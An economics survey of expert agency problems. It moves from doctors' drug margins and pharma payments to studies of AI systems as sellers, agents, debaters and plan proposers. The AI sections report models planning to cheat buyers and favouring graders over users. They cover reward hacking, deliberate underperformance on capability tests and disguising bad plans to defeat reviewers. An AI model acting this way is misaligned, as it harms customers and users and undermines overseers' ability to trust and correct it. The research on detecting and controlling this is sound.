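Japanese doctors traditionally both prescribed and sold drugs, and in 1995 they still dispensed about 80% of prescriptions. The government fixed the retail price of each drug. Manufacturers nearly always charged doctors less, and the doctors kept the difference, which averaged about $43,000 per doctor in 1996. *Experts' agency problems* (Iizuka, 2007) uses the variation in this margin between drugs to test whether doctors preferred drugs with larger margins.

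He studied drugs for high blood pressure and found that the margin influenced doctors' choices, but that the patient's costs influenced them more. In a 2001 version, he estimated that a doctor would make a patient too young for elderly insurance pay up to 79 cents more in order to earn another dollar.

The 2001 version also estimates that abolishing the margin would cut use of these drugs by up to 14% and spending on them by up to 21%. Elderly patients paid a fixed charge per visit, so a more expensive drug cost them nothing extra. If they had paid for drugs on the same terms as younger patients, spending would have fallen by 17%. Doctors seem to have been less careful with money that wasn't the patient's, as taxi drivers in Athens were when an employer paid the fare.

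These estimates assume that drug prices would have stayed the same, but manufacturers would probably have changed them if doctors had lost their margins. Lower use would also not necessarily be better for patients, because untreated high blood pressure is dangerous. In *Physician Agency and Adoption of Generic Pharmaceuticals* (2012), Iizuka found a clearer sign of waste in how Japanese doctors chose between brand-name drugs and their generic equivalents. The doctors often ignored what patients would save by taking the generic, and they responded to differences in their own margins on the two.

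### Meals and payments from drug companies

A drug company can give a doctor a stake in prescribing its product even if she doesn't sell it. US drug companies spent $23 billion on marketing to doctors in 2012. Much of this marketing is done by company representatives who visit doctors, often with a meal, and describe a drug's benefits. If a doctor then prescribes more of the drug, she may have learned something useful, or she may be returning a favour.

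Companies also seek out doctors who already prescribe a lot, so simply comparing doctors who accept meals with those who don't exaggerates the effect of meals on prescribing. *Nothing for something* (Carey, Daly and Li, 2025) avoids this problem by comparing each doctor's prescribing just before and just after a payment. The data, as described in a 2024 version of the paper, cover 99 cancer drugs, more than 20,000 doctors and a 20% sample of patients in traditional Medicare from 2014 to 2018. Meals made up 97% of the payments, and 90% of payments were under $35.

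Doctors' spending on a drug rose in the month they received a payment for it and stayed higher for about ten months, an increase of 4% over a year. Doctors also began giving cancer drugs to patients who were less likely to die. This change alone should have lowered the death rate among the patients they treated, but Carey and colleagues found no improvement in survival. They can rule out a fall in one-year mortality of more than about 0.74 percentage points, from an average of roughly 18%.

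If the visits had taught doctors to use better drugs, patients should have lived longer, and the doctors would presumably have remembered the lesson for more than ten months. The results therefore suggest that the visits influenced doctors more than they educated them. They don't show that the extra prescribing shortened anyone's life. The mortality figures also include many patients whose treatment a meal did not change, so a benefit to a few could be hard to detect. But Carey and colleagues calculate that even the largest improvement consistent with their data would not justify the extra spending.

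Medicare paid doctors 104.3% of a cancer drug's average sales price, which already gave them a reason to choose expensive drugs. They received $430 above the average price for a $10,000 drug, but only $43 for a $1,000 drug. This margin can't fully explain why meals from drug companies affect what doctors prescribe, because Carey, Lieber and Miller (2021) found an effect of similar size for drugs that patients take at home, on which doctors earn no such margin.

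Other research gives more direct evidence of harm. Carey and colleagues cite work by Agha and Zeltzer, who found that marketing led doctors to prescribe more blood thinners to patients for whom the drugs were unsuitable. Mitchell and co-authors found that marketing made cancer treatment less likely to follow clinical guidelines.

Payments from drug companies can still help if doctors would otherwise prescribe too little. Grennan, Myers and colleagues (2025) studied a class of drugs for heart and circulatory disease. Some academic medical centres restrict what their doctors may accept from companies, and these rules also affect how much companies pay doctors elsewhere. The researchers could therefore examine changes in payments that did not result from a doctor's own prescribing.

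In Grennan and colleagues' model, a few large manufacturers charge high prices, which hold prescribing below the best level. *No Free Lunch?* reports that payments to doctors raise prescribing closer to that level. The same increase would do harm where doctors already prescribed too much. The paper also reports that companies target the doctors who respond most to payments, whose patients are not necessarily the ones who would gain most from the drug.

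### What the public database changed

The Physician Payments Sunshine Act, a 2010 US law, required drug companies to record their payments to doctors and make them public. The records in the resulting database, Open Payments, start in August 2013. Patients can look up a doctor's payments without asking the doctor, which avoids some of the awkwardness that made disclosure backfire in laboratory experiments. Doctors can stay out of the database only by turning down payments, such as free meals, whereas Indian insurance agents could avoid disclosure by selling a different product.

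Carey and colleagues found that 67% of the doctors in their sample accepted at least one payment for a cancer drug between 2014 and 2018, and that these payments still increased prescribing. Disclosure therefore did not end the payments or their influence. It may have reduced both, but the database can't show this because it contains no payments from before companies had to report them.

A review of 36 studies of financial incentives and prescribing found that more than half did not account for companies' habit of targeting heavy prescribers. The database has improved research by letting researchers match a dated payment to what the same doctor prescribed that month.

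### Patients who are doctors

Swiss physicians and their families may have fewer operations because they know more or because they are healthier. Childbirth allows a better comparison, between doctors and other women who give birth in similar circumstances.

*Physicians Treating Physicians* (Johnson and Rehavi, 2015) compares mothers who were doctors with comparable mothers who were not, using births in California and Texas. The doctors were about 10% less likely to have a caesarean, so if 30 of every 100 other mothers had one, about 27 of every 100 doctors would. Only a quarter of the difference arose because the doctors went to different hospitals or obstetricians.

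Johnson and Rehavi tested whether money influenced treatment by looking at hospitals owned by health maintenance organisations (HMOs), which are insurers that also provide care. An HMO that owns the hospital bears the cost of a caesarean instead of billing another insurer for it. Financial incentives had little effect on how obstetricians treated mothers who were doctors, but did affect how they treated other mothers. A fixed preference for vaginal birth among doctors would not explain this difference. Mothers who were doctors also had better health outcomes, so obstetricians were probably not denying them caesareans they needed.

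Johnson told WRVO (2013), a public radio station, that a mother with medical knowledge can push back when an obstetrician departs from the best treatment, and that obstetricians probably don't realize that money influences them. Obstetricians might also take more care with a colleague even if she says nothing. The comparison can't separate the effect of her knowledge from the effect of this extra care.

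Frakes, Gruber and Jena (2019), in *Is Great Information Good Enough?*, found a much smaller advantage. They used ten years of records from the US Military Health System to compare the care doctors received as patients with the care of similar patients who were not doctors. Doctors did only slightly better at getting care recommended in guidelines and avoiding care classed as wasteful in guidelines, and not on every measure. Frakes and colleagues conclude that giving patients more information would do little to improve care. In remarks quoted by The Hospitalist, they suggest that even very well-informed patients may defer to the doctor treating them.

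The two studies' results differ partly because Johnson and Rehavi studied one decision in which obstetricians often had money at stake, while Frakes and colleagues studied many kinds of care in a system that pays many of its doctors a salary. A patient's knowledge offers less protection when the doctor has little reason to exploit ignorance. When doctors are patients, they may also skip recommended care because they are busy, and a dermatologist may know little about the guidelines for heart disease.

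The results are also closer to each other than they first appear, because even in childbirth, nine out of ten caesareans would still have taken place if every mother had been as well informed as a doctor. Patients' ignorance gives doctors some room to follow their own interests, but most treatment seems to depend on what doctors believe is right and are used to doing.

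## Evidence from AI systems acting as the expert

Researchers can write an AI system's objective into its instructions, whereas they have to infer what a surgeon or broker wants. They can also put the system in the same situation hundreds of times and see how its decisions change. But developers replace models often, and a finding about the models tested may not hold for the next version.

### AI sellers in a repair market

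In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei reran Dulleck and colleagues' repair market with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024). The repair costs and buyers' payoffs were the same, but each group of four sellers and four buyers met only once.

When Claude played both sides, every buyer visited a seller if sellers were liable for leaving the problem unsolved. Without liability, no buyer did in any simulation, even with verifiability. In theory, competition should lower prices enough for trade to take place under all three rules, but Claude set prices too high for buyers who expected to be cheated. The buyers were usually right to expect this. When told to maximise its own payoff, the seller nearly always planned to do the small repair and charge for the large one, and it often planned to cheat even when given no objective. Instructions to care about fairness or about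 both sides' total payoff made it mostly honest in the unprotected market, but buyers couldn't see these instructions and still stayed away.

Erlei then ran the market with human buyers. Some faced human sellers, and others faced Claude instructed to care only about the seller's payoff. The table gives the combined earnings of four buyers and of four sellers.

| Protection | Buyers facing people | Buyers facing Claude | Human sellers | Claude sellers |
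|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| Verifiability | 8.6 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| Liability | 10.1 | 7.6 | 5.2 | 12.4 |

Four buyers who all stayed out would have earned 6.4. Without liability, buyers therefore did worse with AI sellers than if they had stayed out, although they did better with human sellers. The AI sellers earned more than human sellers under every rule, so a business would have reason to use them even where its customers lose. Human sellers were more honest than their incentives required, and only about 30% planned to cheat anyone.

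Buyers were partly aware of the danger. Without protection, 66% visited a human seller, but only 44 to 50% visited an AI seller. The difference disappeared under liability.

One version of the experiment tested whether equal profits keep an AI seller honest. Erlei gave Claude the records of 300 decisions by human buyers and the prices they had seen. Under verifiability, Claude then charged 4 for the small repair and 8 for the large one, earning 2 from either. Buyers came as often as they did to human sellers, but Claude did the small repair every time. Slight guilt may be enough to keep a person honest at such prices, but Claude's instructions did not favour the honest repair.

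### Showing buyers what the AI is for

A business that sells through an AI system can choose the system's objective and, in principle, show it to customers. Most human sellers delegated their pricing and repair decisions to Claude when Erlei gave them the option. Of those who could choose Claude's objective, most chose either their own payoff or the total payoff of both sides, and a fifth chose fairness. The table shows the results in the market with no other protection.

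| Claude's objective | Can buyers see it? | Share of possible gains achieved | Earnings per buyer | Earnings per seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the seller | Yes | 74% | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Chosen by the seller | No | 52% | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Always the seller's payoff | Yes | 52% | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Always the seller's payoff | No | 51% | 1.2 | 1.9 |

Disclosure worked by changing which sellers buyers chose. When buyers could see the AI sellers' objectives, the share who chose one that maximised total payoff rose from 20% to 58%, and the share who chose a self-interested one fell from 53% to 11%. When every AI seller was self-interested, disclosure mainly drove buyers away.

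Sellers earned most when the AI was self-interested and buyers couldn't tell, so in an unprotected market sellers may not disclose the AI's objective unless a rule requires it. The experiment doesn't show how sellers would respond to such a rule, because they didn't know that buyers might see the objective they chose. Buyers could rely on what they saw because Erlei controlled the software, whereas a business's announcement that its AI was fair would be cheap talk.

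Even a seller's true objective can mislead a buyer who doesn't think through what it permits. In the markets where Claude played both buyer and seller under liability, sellers instructed to maximise total payoff overcharged 92% of the time, since overcharging doesn't change the total.

### AI buyers who return

Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, used a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, for both buyers and sellers. In a single round with no protection, buyers again stayed out of the market, except when sellers had instructions to maximise total payoff. Those sellers charged so little that they lost money.

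Prices fell over 16 rounds, and nearly all buyers were trading by the fourth. Self-interested sellers still did the small repair and charged for the large one almost every time. The buyer models responded to low prices but not to which repair was more profitable for the seller, so competition reduced what buyers paid but not how often they were cheated.

Letting buyers recognise sellers from earlier rounds helped or hurt them, depending on the sellers' instructions. When sellers were self-interested, four buyers earned a total of 160 if they couldn't recognise sellers and 55 if they could. They would have earned about 102 by staying out of the market. When sellers had no stated objective, recognition raised buyers' earnings from 103 to 184. Verifiability brought no consistent benefit either. The sellers' objective mattered more than recognition or verifiability. Markets in which sellers cared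 about fairness or total payoff achieved about 340 to 350 of a possible 384, while the others achieved between about 150 and 320.

### Personal agents that recommend dearer options

A personal AI agent, which shops or books for a user, is supposed to act in that user's interest. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) tested whether such agents recommend more expensive options to richer people. They invented 32 users, half of them wealthy and half in financial trouble, and gave 13 models access to the users' profiles or email. Both groups made the same requests, such as finding a flight to Chicago for a meeting. The agent then recommended five options from a fixed list of 200.

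Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to richer users in every type of purchase that gave usable results. The table shows the average gap between rich and poor users for some of the models.

| Model | Flights | Health insurance, per month |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $176 | $151 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | $141 | $133 |
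| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | $56 |

Most of the gap came from agents steering richer users towards more expensive insurance. Compared with those of an agent that knew nothing about the user, their recommendations were $172 a month more expensive for rich users and only $14 a month cheaper for poor ones.

This alone doesn't show that the agents served anyone badly, since a rich traveller may well prefer a better seat. Requests for the cheapest flight are a clearer test. Gemini 2.5 Flash responded with flights averaging $336 for rich users and $128 for poor ones, and models rarely mentioned that they had weighed anything besides price. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, though, this plain instruction removed most of the gap, leaving about $20. A numerical price limit, which a user can set without knowing how the agent is biased, brought the gap close to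 zero in most of the capable models, though not in Gemini 2.5 Flash.

These agents received no commission, and their instructions were neutral. The gap still counts as bias because the agent recommended something other than what the user asked for. Unlike the bias in the standard example, it varies with the user's wealth, and the user doesn't know its size.

Whether withholding information from the agent helped depended on what Priyanshu and colleagues withheld. Removing the financial part of the user's profile almost eliminated the gap on flights in the capable models. Hiding the user's job instead made GPT-5.5's gap on insurance 40% larger. Agents that had no profile and could read only the user's email still produced about a third of the original gap on flights. However, the users were invented and were either clearly rich or clearly poor, so their wealth may have been easier to infer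 than it would be from a real inbox.

### Two models arguing before a weaker judge

A person who can't check an AI adviser's answer could ask another model to argue against it, much as a patient might consult two doctors with opposite biases. Irving and colleagues proposed this method, called debate, in 2018. Two models defend opposite answers, and a weaker judge, a person or another model, decides between them. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer.

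*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises the early experiments by Michael and colleagues (2023), Khan and colleagues (2024) and Kenton and colleagues (2024). Judges were more accurate with debate than with a single adviser who had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Many of the human judges' errors with a single adviser arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

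In several of these experiments, the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. When the judge could see everything the debaters could, debate did not significantly outperform asking the weak AI judge for its answer directly, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). Some of debate's early success may therefore have come from giving the judge missing facts rather than from exposing bad arguments.

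The comparison also handicaps the single adviser. If a coin toss decides which answer she must defend, her recommendation carries no information, as in a babbling equilibrium, and only her evidence can help the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) removed this handicap by having one model propose its own answer and argue for it. In the debates, a critic then chose whether to agree or disagree. The judge could see the whole problem, either a programming task or a visual logic puzzle. The table gives the change in a score that gives equal weight to recognizing right answers and recognizing wrong ones.

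| Debating model | Judge | Task | Gain over a single adviser, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 (could be chance) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (could be chance) |

In three of the five pairings, debate made judges approve wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the two where debate failed, the critic was only about as good as the judge, and the judge tended to report the objections without testing them. Further rounds of argument after the first critique added no measurable benefit. Five pairings are too few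 to establish a general rule, and a computer can verify the answers to both tasks, which isn't true of most advice people seek.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested human judges on unfamiliar scientific and technological subjects, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the subject. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared debate with a single adviser in a similar way, using claims about COVID-19.

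Reading a debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Guessing would give 50%, so about half of this improvement could have come from judges abandoning false beliefs without learning which answer was right. A single adviser, who again had to defend an assigned answer, left accuracy roughly unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but letting judges discuss the debate afterwards added no improvement.

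Debate had mixed effects on AI judges in the same study. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models could usually answer correctly already, so they had less to gain from debate, and it could still lead them to abandon a correct answer.

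### Training a system to win approval

Developers also use judges during training, rewarding a model when the judge approves its answer. This ties reward to results, but the judge sees only apparent success, so a model can get more reward either by being right more often or by making its wrong answers more convincing.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems with known answers, using the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. When the judge saw only the model's solution, the judge's approval kept rising while the model's accuracy first improved and then fell.

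The researchers then added a critic, which earned a reward whenever the judge rejected the solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when they rewarded the model for correct answers directly. With the critic, accuracy also stayed near its peak. This matters more than the higher peak, because a developer who doesn't know the right answers can't tell when accuracy has started to fall and training should stop.

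Kenton and colleagues also had to restrain the critic. In early trials, its critiques grew longer and it won on almost every problem, because length swayed the judge. They solved this by limiting critiques to 150 words, although this cut off some useful explanations. They also discuss a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which accuracy rose but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues think the results differed partly because Wells and colleagues used easier problems and restricted how much their model could reason.

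The evidence that training on human approval has the same effect is weaker than it once seemed. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained Llama 2 7B to answer questions about long passages and DeepSeek-Coder 7B to write programs. Human approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but correctness barely changed. In one test, reviewers with three minutes per question approved 41% of wrong answers before the training and 65% afterwards.

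These figures are now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, it no longer supported the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people. Kenton and colleagues showed that approval and accuracy can move in opposite directions when the judge is a weaker AI model, but how far this happens with human reviewers is uncertain.

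### What people believe about the systems they use

A reviewer can correct for an AI system's bias only if he has some idea of it. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2026), He, Shorrer and Xia asked people to make choices about risk, patience, generosity and strategy, and then to predict what GPT-4o would choose for a human user. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to people's choices than to GPT-4o's. Each person also tended to predict that the model would make the same choice they had. People with more experience of AI did no better.

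Such mistakes can make an improvement in AI harmful. Suppose a user's loss from delegating is the square of the distance between the AI's choice and their ideal, but they notice only half of that distance. If they decide for themselves, they lose 2 in time and effort. When the AI's choice is 3 away from their ideal, they expect to lose 2.25 by delegating, so they decide for themselves. If a developer reduces the distance to 2, they expect to lose only 1 and delegate, but they actually lose 4, twice as much as before the improvement. He and his colleagues derive this possibility from a more general model, though their experiment measured people's beliefs and not the resulting losses.

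The buyers in Erlei's market, by contrast, trusted AI sellers less than human ones. They knew they were dealing with a seller, who had an obvious reason to cheat. People may be less suspicious of a system that acts for them and has no visible conflict of interest.

Even an AI system with no aims of its own can serve a user badly if he can't explain what he wants. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 people choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs and then write instructions for an AI agent. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 received a person's choices and another received the instructions. Both then predicted what that person would choose from 13 new pairs. The copy with the choices was right 74% of the time and the copy with the instructions 71%. Two past choices were as useful as the written instructions. GPT-5.4 gave similar results.

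The participants also had to choose which of the two agents would act for them. Most chose the one they believed was better, but they picked the more accurate agent no more often than they would have by chance.

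## What the models predict about approving AI plans

An official who has to approve an AI system's plan for a new water supply could first ask other AI systems to assess it. Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes organising complex work through what he calls an open agency. Several AI models draft competing plans, independent models criticise and compare them, and others carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with budgets and schedules. People set the goals and revise the plan as results come in. Drexler contrasts this with a single agent that doesn't disclose its plans. He adds that arbitrarily capable models could fill any of the roles, because dividing the work among models doesn't require limiting what each can do.

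This section applies the economic models to approving AI plans. Its conclusions are deductions from the models' assumptions, not findings about AI systems, and they are only as reliable as those assumptions.

### What approval adds to delegation

If the official knows nothing about a plan except what the AI tells him, he can only approve everything it recommends or reject everything, as in the accept-or-reject model of Garfagnini and colleagues. Reviewing plans one by one therefore achieves no more than deciding once whether to delegate.

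The right to refuse can even make the proposals worse. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) studies an expert who shares the principal's preferences among the available projects but ignores the value of rejecting them all. To avoid rejection, she favours projects that will look better to the principal when she recommends them, even when both would prefer another.

For example, suppose the existing water supply is worth 6.5 to the official. Plan A is worth 4 or 8, plan B is worth 1 or 10, and all four combinations are equally likely. The AI knows what each plan is worth and values the plans as he does, but gets nothing if he refuses. If it always recommended the better plan, it would recommend B when B was worth 10 and A otherwise. A would then be worth 6 on average, less than the existing supply, so he would refuse it. The AI would therefore do better to recommend B even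 when B was worth 1, because he would accept it.

In one equilibrium, the person reviewing the AI's plans approves plan B every time and plan A a quarter of the time. When A is worth 4 and B is worth 1, the AI recommends B 40% of the time. The reviewer gets 7.7 on average, but would get 8 by letting the AI decide.

An approval right is more useful when the reviewer has information about the plan or the AI that didn't come from the AI. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) analyses a monitor that can't judge plans but can detect the AI's bias. In this model, approval lets the AI do as it likes, and refusal leads to the best action the reviewer could choose unaided.

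Suppose the AI's bias in the standard example is equally likely to be 0 or 0.4. The reviewer loses 0.08 on average if he always approves and 0.083 if he always refuses. If he learns the bias first, he can approve when the AI is unbiased and refuse when it is biased, which cuts his expected loss to about 0.042. But if he leaves the decision to a monitor with a bias of 0.1 in the same direction, the monitor approves in both cases and his expected loss returns to 0.08.

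### When the AI knows far more

A reviewer who knows less has more reason to delegate, provided the AI's bias stays the same. Suppose the state can lie anywhere in a range of width L, where the standard example uses a width of 1. Then

- expected loss from deciding unaided = L²/12
- expected loss from full delegation = b²

Delegation is better if the AI's bias, b, is less than L/√12, or about 0.289L, where L is the width of the question. The reviewer should therefore delegate a question of width 2 to an AI with a bias of 0.4, but not a question of width 1.

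This advantage disappears if bias grows in step with the range.

| Width of the range, L | Loss from deciding unaided | Loss from delegating, bias fixed at 0.4 | Loss from delegating, bias of 0.4 × L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 1.333 | 0.16 | 2.56 |

In the last column, delegation is always the worse choice, and the harm it does grows with the square of L. If the bias were only 0.1 × L, delegation would remove 88% of the loss from deciding unaided at every width, so a wider gap in knowledge would no longer strengthen the case for delegating.

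There is little evidence about how an AI system's bias changes as it becomes more capable. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini the same questions many times and divided their errors into a consistent part and a random part. The longer the models reasoned, the larger the random share. In one model family, larger models were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones.

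In the standard example, random errors with variance v raise the loss from delegation to b² + v. The reviewer can reduce v by averaging several attempts, but averaging doesn't reduce the consistent bias, b. The results are therefore mildly encouraging, but they concern the share of the errors that is random, not the size of b. Most of the tasks were test questions, which may also reveal little about what a system would favour in a plan with real consequences.

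Bergemann and colleagues prove that if more capable systems are more biased, testing their capability achieves no more than setting one cap for all. Suppose a weaker system has a bias of 0.1 and a stronger one a bias of 0.3, so the best caps on their actions are 0.9 and 0.7. The stronger system could deliberately do badly on the test to get the looser cap. If more capable systems are less biased, testing can help the reviewer set caps, because the looser cap goes to high scorers and a weak system can't fake a high score.

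### Valuing success and valuing approval

More knowledge makes an AI safer if its only fault is that it values success too highly. In the accept-or-reject example, 40 plans in 100 are good, and the reviewer gains 1 from a good plan and loses 2 from a bad one. If the AI gains 6 from a good plan and loses 2 from a bad one, it recommends any plan with at least a 25% chance of success, while the reviewer needs a chance of at least two-thirds.

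The table shows what happens as the AI gets better at telling good plans from bad ones.

| How often the AI judges a plan correctly | Plans it recommends, of 100 | Share of those that are good | Reviewer's gain per plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 40% | 0 |
| 70% | 46 | 61% | 0 |
| 80% | 44 | 73% | 0.08 |
| 90% | 42 | 86% | 0.24 |
| 100% | 40 | 100% | 0.40 |

In the first two rows, the reviewer refuses every plan. In the last row, the AI's bias does no harm, because the AI now recognises all bad plans and also loses from them.

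Now suppose the AI shares the reviewer's payoffs but also gets 3 whenever he approves a plan. It gets 4 from a good plan and 1 from a bad one, so it recommends all 100 however much it knows. The reviewer's gain is 0 in every row. The AI recommends bad plans because the reward for approval exceeds the 2 it loses from each one. If the reward were less than 2, a perfectly informed AI would still withhold the bad plans.

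When an AI wants its plans approved, the reviewer has to rely on his own checks, which the AI has a reason to defeat. Suppose he judges plans correctly 80% of the time. Out of 100 plans, he approves 32 good ones and 12 bad ones, for an average gain of 0.08 per plan. If the AI could disguise five of the 48 bad plans he would have caught, he would do better to refuse every plan.

Training may produce this second kind of bias. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes an experiment on versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a training run. The researchers gave copies of the model different beliefs about what its grader wanted and compared how the copies behaved. On several tasks, later versions increasingly sided with the grader over users or developers. They also broke promises to be honest when they believed the grader cared more about completing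 the task. The run left out safety training, which is meant to prevent such behaviour, so the results don't show how the released model behaves.

### Adding AI reviewers

An official who can't check a plan himself may ask several AI systems to check it. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, show that a user can do as well with several misaligned systems as with one aligned system, if some weighted average of their aims matches the user's. Their example is medical AI systems that each favour one company's drugs. If every relevant company has a system, these preferences cancel out and leave the shared aim of treating the patient well.

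In the standard example, the condition holds when the biases lie on both sides of zero. Give a system with a bias of −0.1 a weight of two-thirds and one with a bias of 0.2 a weight of one-third. Their weighted loss is then

- ⅔(y − θ + 0.1)² + ⅓(y − θ − 0.2)² = (y − θ)² + 0.02

which is the principal's own loss plus a constant. No weights can do this for biases of 0.1 and 0.2, or for any number of copies with the same bias. The condition doesn't guarantee a good outcome by itself, because Collina and colleagues also assume that providers fix in advance how their systems will converse and that the user responds well to those rules.

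A developer can give copies of one model opposing aims, for example by rewarding one for getting a plan approved and another for getting it rejected. But the copies may still overlook the same faults. Two reviewers who each miss 20% of bad plans will both miss only 4% if their errors are independent, but 20% if they always miss the same plans.

Using models from different companies helps less than their number suggests, because their errors are correlated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related, with the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. In general, n judges whose errors have an average correlation of r provide about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more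 models with the same average correlation could never raise that above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have all agreed on a wrong answer.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten models provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges, and changing the model family or the style of prompt did not eliminate shared errors. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that more capable models made more similar mistakes, and that AI judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after adjusting for accuracy. These studies measured errors on questions with known answers, so they don't show whether the models would also share a bias about which plans to favour.

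### Incentives for a system that may not respond to them

Bonuses, liability and reputation work only on an agent that cares about what it stands to gain or lose. Most AI systems have no income or property, so a fine falls on the developer. The developer may respond by training the system differently, but then the incentives that matter are the developer's. The threat of a bad reputation won't influence a system that doesn't care whether people use it again.

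In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Carlier and Davidson suggest that computing time could replace wages if a system wanted it. Bergemann and colleagues, like Rauba and colleagues, defend treating AI systems as agents that pursue goals. They point to experiments in which models chose consistently enough to be described as pursuing goals, and expect competition to favour systems that behave coherently.

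If an AI does respond to rewards, they allow much better oversight in the model than approval alone. A monitor that knows the AI's bias and can set the AI's reward for each action can make it do exactly what the monitor wants. The reviewer then loses only the square of the monitor's bias, or 0.01 if that bias is 0.1, however biased the AI is. Bergemann and colleagues also design a set of reward schedules that eliminates this loss, provided the designer knows a limit on how biased the monitor can be. But these results require the AI to weigh rewards against its own aims exactly as the model assumes.

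A system that doesn't respond to incentives can be easier to correct. If it always proposes 0.1 more than it should, whatever the reviewer does, the reviewer can subtract 0.1 and get the right answer. This stops working if developers train later versions on the reviewer's approvals, because training will then favour proposals that still lead to the higher action after the correction.

### Testing the assumptions

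Most of these calculations assume that the reviewer knows the AI's bias. If he doesn't, his expected loss from full delegation is the square of the average bias plus its variance. If the AI has a known bias of 0.2, his expected loss is 0.04. If its bias is unknown but averages zero with a standard deviation of 0.3, his expected loss is 0.09, slightly more than if he decided unaided. Research that reveals a system's bias is therefore useful even if it doesn't reduce the bias. Limiting what the system may use, as Fudenberg and Liang propose, is another response to the same uncertainty.

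The models also assume that the reviewer knows every action the AI might take. Carlier and Davidson recount an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask a machine to reverse ocean acidification. It develops a catalyst that works but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. Anyone who understood this would refuse the plan, but an approval right offers no protection against consequences that the plan leaves out or that the reviewer fails to recognise.

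Even a complete plan may be too difficult for the reviewer to follow. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority to AI systems that select the options and frame the trade-offs. The reviewer may keep the right to decide while the system determines which options he chooses from. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) treats unverified AI output as cheap talk and ranks verifiable disclosure as more trustworthy. Drexler suggests that poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection. Rejecting them would encourage clearer explanations, but Che and colleagues' result suggests that it could also lead an AI to propose plans that are easy to defend instead of better ones.

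A reviewer has less need to understand a plan that is carried out in small steps, because he can stop it after a bad result. This works if the harm appears early and is still reversible. It doesn't protect him from a system that behaves well until the stakes are high, as the enemy does in Sobel's model.

Most of the models also limit how much the principal can lose. When the AI in the table above judges plans correctly 90% of the time, each plan the reviewer approves is worth about 0.57 to him. If one approved plan in 1,000 also caused a disaster that harmed him by more than about 570 times the value of a success, he would do better to refuse them all. He could not judge this risk well from experience, since he would have a 37% chance of approving 1,000 plans without a disaster. He might also approve plans that were good for him on average but would harm other people if a disaster occurred.

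### How much weight the models can bear

Hanson replied to Carlier and Davidson that critics can accuse any theory of relying on unproven assumptions. He also rejected the complaint that models of principals who overlook a harmful action would be too simple to learn anything from, arguing that the supply and demand model is simple and still useful.

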